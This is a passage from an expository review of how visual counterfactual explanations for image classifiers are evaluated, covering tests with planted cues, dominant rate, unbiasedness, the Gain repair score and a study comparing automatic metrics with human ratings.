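Bender and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They call the scores necessary but not sufficient, and rely first on gain, then on images chosen at random, and last on the scores. They argue that a meaningless edit cannot raise the gain, because a classifier learns nothing from it. DiDAE did have a higher gain (35.5%) than SCE (23.4%) on this task, but SCE still beat DiME (16.0%) and FastDiME (13.1%). A method can evidently produce many unrealistic edits and still have enough useful ones to do well. The photographs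 of strangers might also raise the gain, since blond men are rare in the skewed training data and more pictures of them would help the classifier.

The random images let readers judge realism by eye. The paper shows 16 faces with two edits each from every method, without filtering out failures. This reveals faults as common as SCE's masks but can easily miss rarer ones. The detector found no face in 3.84% of L-DVCE's edits. If a method ruined edits at that rate, the probability that 32 independently chosen edits would include no ruined ones is $0.9616^{32}$, or about 29%. Bender and colleagues leave for future work a blinded study in which people would judge unfiltered edits from every method.

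A realism score for each image would find such failures even if it didn't determine the ranking, but it could not show what they mean. For example, a detector could have flagged the smile edits in which SCE added heavy makeup or black outlines, but it would not have shown whether the classifier had really learned to respond to those features. It can help to test the suspected feature on a real photograph, as Jeanneret and colleagues did with the frown.

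## Does the edit show what the classifier uses? Tests with known answers, 2020 to 2026

To score fidelity, researchers need to know what the explained classifier relies on, and they cannot learn this from an ordinary dataset. CelebA's labels record that a woman is smiling and has high cheekbones, but not whether a network trained on those labels responds to her mouth, her cheeks or something that has no label. Researchers can inspect the network's millions of weights, but cannot tell from them which of these features it uses.

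An image can have more than one faithful counterfactual edit, even when we know exactly how the classifier works. Suppose the mouth and the cheeks can each move from 0 to 2, and a classifier labels a face "smiling" when 2 × mouth + 2 × cheeks − 3 is above 0. A face with both at 0 scores −3. Moving only the mouth to 2 raises the score to 1, and so does moving only the cheeks to 2 or moving both to 1. All three edits are faithful because each changes only what the classifier uses. Moving both is the shortest edit, with a length of 1.41 against 2 for the others, but someone who sees only that edit cannot tell that either feature would have been enough alone.

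Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, argue that an edit supports explicit conclusions only if the method confines it to a chosen region. If only the mouth may change and the decision flips, some change to the mouth was enough to flip it. The classifier may still use the cheeks as well, and the change to the mouth could be adversarial noise.

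Other researchers have built tests in which they know in advance part of what the classifier uses. The cleanest is FakeMNIST, where the label depends on ten coloured pixels and nothing else in the picture predicts it. Photographs of faces always contain other cues that a classifier might use.

### Smile and gender tied together

When Singla and colleagues introduced Progressive Exaggeration in 2020, they trained a smile classifier on CelebA photographs in which smile and gender perfectly predicted each other. They then checked whether edits that changed the classifier's smile decision also changed the person's apparent gender. If both changed, the method had exposed the bias.

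The training photographs do not determine what the classifier learns. It could classify all of them correctly using the mouth, the features that go with gender, or both. If it learned only the mouth, a faithful edit would change only the mouth, and a test that requires the gender features to change too would mark that edit wrong. The generative model can also change both even when the classifier uses only the mouth. If it was trained on the same photographs, which include no smiling faces of one gender, it will probably change the gender whenever it adds a smile.

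Photographs that break the pattern can show what the classifier learned. Suppose a test set contains all four combinations of smile and gender equally often. Half of the photographs then put the two cues in conflict. If the classifier is right whenever the cues agree, and follows gender in a share $p$ of the conflicts, its accuracy is

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} \cdot 1 + \frac{1}{2} (1 - p) = 1 - \frac{p}{2}$$

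An accuracy of 50% means that the classifier always follows gender, and 75% means that it does so in half of the conflicts. If the classifier also makes other mistakes, $p$ is smaller than this formula gives.

In the 2022 DiME paper, Jeanneret and colleagues objected that the entanglement test makes two attributes perfectly correlated, whereas real datasets contain many correlations at once, most of them partial. A method might detect a classifier's total dependence on gender and still miss a slight reliance on lipstick. They proposed the Correlation Difference partly for this reason, but it compares edits with correlations in the labels and does not establish what the classifier uses.

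### Characters with known attributes

In *Explaining Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Velazquez, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) used computer-generated images instead of photographs. They object that CelebA's attributes do not fully describe its images and that some, such as "attractive", are subjective. The attributes in their own dataset describe each image completely, so an edit cannot change an unlabelled feature. On CelebA, an edit can add a frown, which has no label.

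The pictures come from a modified version of Synbols, which generates images of written characters. According to *Bex*, the benchmark's code page, they are black and white, and their attributes include font, rotation and scale. Experimenters can choose how many attributes correlate and how strongly. The code offers four settings, with 6 or 10 correlated attributes at a level of 0.5 or 0.95. These settings address both parts of the DiME paper's objection, because there are many correlations and none is complete.

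The benchmark includes six methods. DiVE, xGEM, Latent-CF and StylEx were built around generative models, while DiCE and Growing Spheres are more general search methods. The benchmark also includes an oracle with full information about which attributes are causal and which merely correlate, as a reference for what a method could achieve with that information.

*Bex* gives every method the code of a picture, the classifier's output and the same image generator, and each method returns one or more altered codes. Because the generator is shared, no method can score higher by using a better one. However, the benchmark does not test a method with the generator its developers would normally use, and on photographs the generator accounts for much of the result.

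A method can return many edits of the same picture, so their number alone is a poor sign of success. Velázquez Dorta (2023) stresses the quality of explanations over their quantity in *Towards Robustness in Computer-based Image Understanding*, the doctoral thesis that contains the benchmark. Velazquez and colleagues also designed a new metric for the comparison because they think existing metrics do not reflect how valuable a method is to its users.

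An experimenter who generates the images can change one attribute and keep the others fixed, which no set of photographs allows. Suppose a classifier was trained to recognise a letter that appeared mostly in one font. The experimenter can redraw the letter in another font with the same rotation, size and position. If the classifier's answer changes, it uses the font. Repeating this for each attribute measures what the classifier has learned, rather than only what it could have learned.

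Black-and-white characters are much simpler than faces. Nobody can list every attribute of a face or change the cheeks without affecting the expression, so a good result on this one synthetic dataset may not carry over to photographs.

### Acting out the answer

In the 2023 ACE paper, Jeanneret and colleagues used a camera to test classifiers on real faces, without synthetic pictures or planted cues. The faces had features suggested by ACE's edits, such as a frown for age and high cheekbones for smiling. The classifiers responded as expected from the edits.

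No generative model edits these photographs, so an editing artefact cannot explain the result. If two photographs of the same person get different labels, some difference between them changed the decision. The frown is the most likely cause, but frowning also narrows the eyes, and the head or the light may shift between shots. Taking several photographs of each expression in random order would help to separate these causes.

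A few examples are also weak evidence of how common the effect is. Suppose the researchers had picked $n$ people at random and the frown had changed the classifier's answer for all of them. We could then be 95% confident that it works for at least a share $0.05^{1/n}$ of people. This lower bound is 5% for one person, 37% for three and 90% for 29. If researchers publish only the examples that worked, even these figures are too high.

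The tests also support individual findings more than the method that produced them. To score ACE this way, someone would have to act out every feature its edits suggested and count the failures too. Even then, the score would miss features that the classifier uses but ACE never suggested.

### Planting cues on faces, squares and tissue

In 2025 Bender and colleagues planted cues in three datasets:

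- **Tagged faces.** They added a mark resembling a copyright tag to the bottom right corner of CelebA photographs, so that it correlated with smiling. The tag hardly varies in appearance or position, which makes it easy to learn.
- **Square.** Each picture shows a square on a plain background and depends on only four numbers: the brightness of the square, the brightness of the background, and the square's horizontal and vertical position. The label depends on whether the square's brightness is above 0.5, but in the training data the background's brightness correlates with it.
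- **Camelyon17.** These are microscope images of tissue that is either benign or malignant. In the chosen subset, all the malignant samples come from one hospital and all the benign ones from another.

The Square dataset tests whether a method edits the small square even when the classifier relies on the large background. Many methods may do this because they try to change as few pixels as possible. On the tagged faces, Bender and colleagues explained two classifiers, a convolutional network (ResNet-18) and a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

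They introduced the dominant rate to check whether a method changes the cue that matters more to the classifier:

$$\text{DR} = \frac{R_{\text{actual}}}{R_{\text{true}}}$$

$R_{\text{true}}$ is how often the classifier follows the dominant cue when it conflicts with the competing one. $R_{\text{actual}}$ is how often the edits change the dominant cue rather than the competing one. Suppose the classifier follows the background in 90% of the pictures where background and square conflict. A method that mainly changes the background in 81% of its edits has a dominant rate of 81/90, or 90%. A method that mainly changes it in every edit gets 111%, even though it overstates the role of the background.

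In October 2026 Bender and colleagues replaced this ratio with a score they call unbiasedness, which treats overstatement and understatement alike. With $r$ for the ratio, it is

$$\text{Unbiasedness} = \exp(-|\ln r|)$$

This equals $r$ when $r$ is below 1 and $1/r$ when $r$ is above 1. The method that always changes the background now scores 90%, the same as the method that changes it in 81% of its edits.

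Both versions compare averages and ignore which edit belongs to which picture. Suppose the classifier depends on the background in 90 pictures and on the square in the other 10. A method could mainly change the square in 10 of those 90 pictures and the background in all of the other 10. It would be wrong about 20 pictures but still get a perfect score, because the background would dominate in 90 of its 100 edits. The result also depends on how researchers scale the features, since they have to decide whether a given change in tissue staining is larger than a given change in tumour probability.

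### Gain: can the edits repair the classifier?

Bender and colleagues' other test avoids comparing features. It measures whether the edits help to remove the classifier's dependence on the planted cue. The procedure, called Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on data with the planted cue and measure its accuracy on test data without the correlation.
2. Make counterfactuals and keep those that flip the classifier's decision.
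3. Ask a teacher whether each edit changed the feature that really defines the class or only the planted cue.
4. If only the cue changed, add the edited picture to the training data with the original's label. If the real feature changed, discard the edit.
5. Train the classifier further on the enlarged dataset and measure its accuracy again.

Suppose the classifier calls a tagged, smiling woman "smiling", and an edit that removes the tag changes its answer. The teacher sees that she is still smiling, so the edited photograph goes into the training data as "smiling". The classifier now has an example of a smile without a tag. The score is the share of errors that disappear:

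$$\text{Gain} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{after}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{before}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{before}}}$$

Raising accuracy from 60% to 80% removes half of the errors, so the Gain is 50%. A negative Gain means the classifier got worse.

The teacher is usually another classifier that learned from data without the planted correlation. Bender and colleagues describe the procedure as a simulated and fully reproducible user study, in which explanations cannot score well just by matching people's expectations. A real user would not have such a teacher, because anyone who had a classifier free of the shortcut would use it instead.

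Gain also covers only one purpose of explanations. Edits that change the real feature are discarded, even if they describe the classifier perfectly. If a smile classifier relies only on the mouth, faithful edits of the mouth add nothing to Gain.

### Results on the planted cues

These are the 2025 results in percent. "Carried over" is the non-adversarial rate, the share of flips that a distilled copy of the classifier reproduces. SCE is Bender and colleagues' own method.

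| Test | Method | Flip rate | Carried over | Dominant rate | Sparsity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged faces, ResNet-18 | ACE | 34.0 | 55.9 | 70.0 | 29.3 | 37.8 |
| | DiME | 88.5 | 12.4 | 74.7 | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| | FastDiME | 57.5 | 14.8 | 86.6 | 7.9 | 8.3 |
| | SCE | 94.0 | 100.0 | 81.7 | 72.5 | 69.6 |
| Tagged faces, ViT | ACE | 59.0 | 54.6 | 100.0 | 64.8 | 16.0 |
| | DiME | 90.0 | 15.6 | 87.5 | 5.2 | −0.4 |
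| | FastDiME | 75.0 | 10.7 | 91.7 | 7.9 | 0.2 |
| | SCE | 66.5 | 63.9 | 100.0 | 95.1 | 30.9 |
| Square, ResNet-18 | ACE | 3.4 | 100.0 | 36.7 | 99.5 | 0.0 |
| | DiME | 31.9 | 28.4 | 0.0 | 92.0 | 9.3 |
| | FastDiME | 24.0 | 36.7 | 7.4 | 87.9 | −3.3 |
| | SCE | 100.0 | 96.1 | 103.9 | 95.4 | 93.4 |
| Camelyon17, ResNet-18 | ACE | 56.5 | 29.2 | 12.8 | 55.0 | 7.0 |
| | DiME | 93.0 | 44.6 | 2.1 | 45.9 | −3.8 |
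| | FastDiME | 77.5 | 60.0 | 64.5 | 55.2 | 16.3 |
| | SCE | 53.0 | 100.0 | 64.8 | 58.0 | 22.0 |

The flip rate is a poor guide to Gain. On the tagged faces with ResNet-18, DiME flips 88.5% of decisions and ACE only 34.0%. But few of DiME's flips carry over to the second network, so ACE flips both networks' decisions in about 19% of all attempts and DiME in about 11%. ACE's edits remove 37.8% of the classifier's errors, while DiME's remove only 3.0%.

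Sparsity can be even more misleading. ACE has the best sparsity on Square, 99.5%, because its few successful edits hardly change more than one feature. But it flips only 3.4% of decisions, and its edits do not repair the classifier at all. When Bender and colleagues remove SCE's smoothing step, its sparsity rises to 100%, while its flip rate drops to 2% and its Gain to 0.

On Camelyon17, the dominant rate reveals a difference between DiME and FastDiME that the other scores miss. The two methods flip both the classifier and its copy at similar rates, about 41% of attempts for DiME and 47% for FastDiME. But DiME almost never changes the dominant cue more than the other one, whereas FastDiME has a dominant rate of 64.5%, much closer to the classifier's own preference. DiME's edits made the classifier slightly worse, while FastDiME's removed 16.3% of its errors. If the hospital is the dominant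 cue, this fits the way the repair works, because the teacher discards edits that change the tissue.

A high dominant rate is not enough, though. FastDiME has the best dominant rate on the tagged faces with ResNet-18 (86.6%) but a Gain of only 8.3%. The dominant rate records which cue changed more, not how much it changed, so a flip caused by faint noise can still count as a change to the dominant cue.

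The dominant rate and Gain can also rank versions of the same method differently. On Square, SCE without its sparsity step has a dominant rate of 25.8% and a Gain of 68.7%. The version without the diffusion model has a higher dominant rate, 55.1%, but a lower Gain, 32.8%. Diversity seems to matter little for the repair. Removing the step that makes SCE's edits differ from each other cuts diversity from 95.5% to 7.4%, but the Gain only from 93.4% to 89.9%.

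SCE has the highest Gain in all four tests, which is good evidence that its edits are useful for this kind of repair. But the same team proposed the method, most of the scores and the datasets, and developers who know the test can build a method that suits it, even unintentionally. Square favours SCE, as its developers later acknowledged, because the square and the background occupy separate areas and SCE works by protecting areas of the picture from change.

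### The same tests a year later

The October 2026 paper repeats two of these tests with a new method, DiDAE. DiDAE moves a network's internal description of a picture along one learned direction, such as "blond", and a diffusion model draws the result. The table compares the 2025 dominant rate with the 2026 unbiasedness, and the two sets of Gains with each other, all in percent.

| Test | Method | Dominant rate, 2025 | Unbiasedness, 2026 | Gain, 2025 | Gain, 2026 |
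|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | ACE | 36.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 38.8 |
| | DiME | 0.0 | 31.6 | 9.3 | 69.1 |
| | FastDiME | 7.4 | 55.3 | −3.3 | 66.3 |
| | SCE | 103.9 | 81.5 | 93.4 | 90.6 |
| | DiDAE | – | 96.5 | – | 77.0 |
| Camelyon17 | ACE | 12.8 | 93.9 | 7.0 | 7.4 |
| | DiME | 2.1 | 43.6 | −3.8 | −3.9 |
| | FastDiME | 64.5 | 42.2 | 16.3 | 15.3 |
| | SCE | 64.8 | 76.4 | 22.0 | 22.2 |
| | DiDAE | – | 56.8 | – | 35.0 |

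On Camelyon17 the Gains hardly change between the two papers, but ACE's fidelity score rises from 12.8% to 93.9%. The new formula cannot explain the rise, because it alters only ratios above 100%. The features may partly explain it, since Bender and colleagues compared tissue type with hospital in 2025 but tumour probability with staining intensity in 2026. Readers would conclude from the 2025 paper that ACE usually changes the wrong cue on these images, but from the 2026 paper that it balances the two cues almost perfectly.

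On Square, ACE, DiME and FastDiME barely helped in 2025 but now remove between 39% and 69% of the errors. The new figures are averages over four runs, and ACE's standard deviation is 38.8, as large as its average. Two runs with no Gain and two with a Gain of 77.6% would produce this average and standard deviation. A single run can therefore make the same method look useless or very good.

DiME and FastDiME achieve these Gains even though their edits flip both the classifier and its copy for only 8.0% and 6.9% of the original pictures. These figures count only the edit of each picture that makes the classifier most confident in the target class. Bender and colleagues concede that a few reasonable edits may be enough to repair a classifier on a simple dataset. Alternatively, some edits that did not carry over to the copy may still have helped. A noisy edit that flips the classifier but leaves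 the picture's meaning intact counts as a false counterfactual, so it can enter the training data with its original label unless an automatic check rejects it as unrealistic. In either case, a high Gain does not mean that most of a method's edits are good explanations.

Gain also depends on the teacher and on the classifier under repair. In one run on a ResNet-18 that classified hair colour in CelebA, DiDAE's Gain was 32.7% with a teacher that judged every edit. It fell to 20.9% when a person instead judged each group of edits made along the same direction as a whole. When Bender and colleagues replaced the ResNet-18 with a linear classifier on top of the network that DiDAE edits, the Gain rose to 70.6%. Gains from different papers are comparable only if the teacher and classifier match.

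DiDAE's edit directions and the network that scores its edits both rely on CelebA annotations, which favours DiDAE on unbiasedness and diversity as well as on sparsity. Bender and colleagues say they found no independent network reliable enough to use for scoring instead. On Square, DiDAE edits a description produced by a network that had learned the dataset's known factors. A user searching for an unknown shortcut has neither advantage.

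Camelyon17 is the fairer test in this respect, because DiDAE's directions there came from unlabelled data. DiDAE's Gain is also higher there, at 35.0% compared with 22.2% for SCE. But DiDAE's result varied by 10 points over four runs, and SCE's comes from a single run, so the lead is uncertain.

### Did the classifier learn the planted cue?

A planted cue gives a known answer only if the classifier picked it up. Bender and colleagues report accuracies for some of their 2026 classifiers before repair, averaged over the combinations of class and cue. Applying the formula from the smile and gender example gives an upper limit on how often each classifier follows the misleading cue in a conflict:

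| Task | Misleading cue | Accuracy before repair | Follows the cue in conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crocodile or lizard | surroundings | 57% | at most 86% |
| Whether a picture contains the number 128 | the number 713 | 74% | at most 52% |
| Fireboat or lifeboat | water jet | 95.5% | at most 9% |

The fireboat classifier learned its planted cue, a water jet, to some extent. It correctly classified 98.8% of photographs with a jet and 93.4% of those without one. Because it was usually right without the jet, an edit that left the jet unchanged could still be faithful for most photographs. A test that required every edit to change the jet would give such edits a lower score.

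For this classifier, Bender and colleagues also checked whether DiDAE could find the jet among 6,144 directions. They used a simple approximation of the classifier to predict which edits would flip it. Then they generated the edited images, ran the real classifier on them, and analysed each image again to confirm that the intended feature had changed. The water jet correctly ranked first. Of its 444 predicted flips, 109 occurred in the real classifier, and 92 of those passed the final check. The direction with the second-most predicted flips had 309, but only 4 passed.

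They then applied the same procedure to a classifier of freight and passenger cars without planting a shortcut. It pointed to rail tracks, a shortcut that nobody had reported for these classes. In some edits the car disappeared, and the classifier classified the empty track as a freight car. Further training with the edits produced a Gain of 21.6%, though accuracy rose only from 96.4% to 97.2%.

The whole Gain is smaller than the effect of correcting one photograph. The test set contained 28 photographs of freight cars with tracks, and the classifier had got one of them wrong. Correcting it would raise the accuracy of that group by 1/28, or 3.6 points, and the average over the four groups by 0.9 points. The empty tracks are more persuasive evidence of the shortcut than the score. The paper's first author acted as the teacher in this experiment and decided which directions were spurious.

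### Automatic scores and people's ratings

Tests with known answers can check whether an edit shows what the classifier uses, but not whether people find the explanation clear or useful. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compared seven automatic scores with human ratings, but on tabular data rather than images. The tasks were to predict whether a mushroom is poisonous, how obese a person is and whether someone has heart disease.

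The 167 participants rated 85 explanations, with about 24 sets of ratings for each. An explanation showed the original values beside the altered ones and highlighted the differences. Participants judged whether the prediction seemed accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. The five ratings were mostly correlated, so Liedeker and colleagues averaged them into one quality score.

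Several of the automatic scores have counterparts for images. Sparsity counts the changed features, proximity is the $L_1$ distance, and the oracle score multiplies the target-class probabilities from two separately trained classifiers. Another score, completeness, comes close to testing fidelity. It uses SHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among the input features, to measure what share of the five most important features' credit belongs to those the explanation changed. If these five have credits of 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1, changing only the first two gives a score of 7/10.

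Correlations between the automatic scores and the ratings were generally weak and differed a lot between datasets. Predictions of the ratings did not reliably improve when more scores were combined, and often got worse. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that current scores miss important parts of what people value in an explanation.

The study's design limits this conclusion. With 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, it could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more. All the explanations came from Van Looveren and Klaise's prototype method, and all changed the decision. Their average ratings were also close together, with a standard deviation of 0.22 on a four-point scale. Scores may fail to rank explanations this similar even if they could separate a good method from a terrible one.

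The result may also not apply to pictures. People can easily see that an edited face has a smeared mouth, but they may not notice an implausible combination of blood pressure and cholesterol. Realism scores might therefore agree better with people's ratings when the explanations are images. Fidelity would still be hard to rate for either kind of data, because participants see the explanation but not what the classifier uses. An explanation that changed plausible but irrelevant features could still satisfy them.
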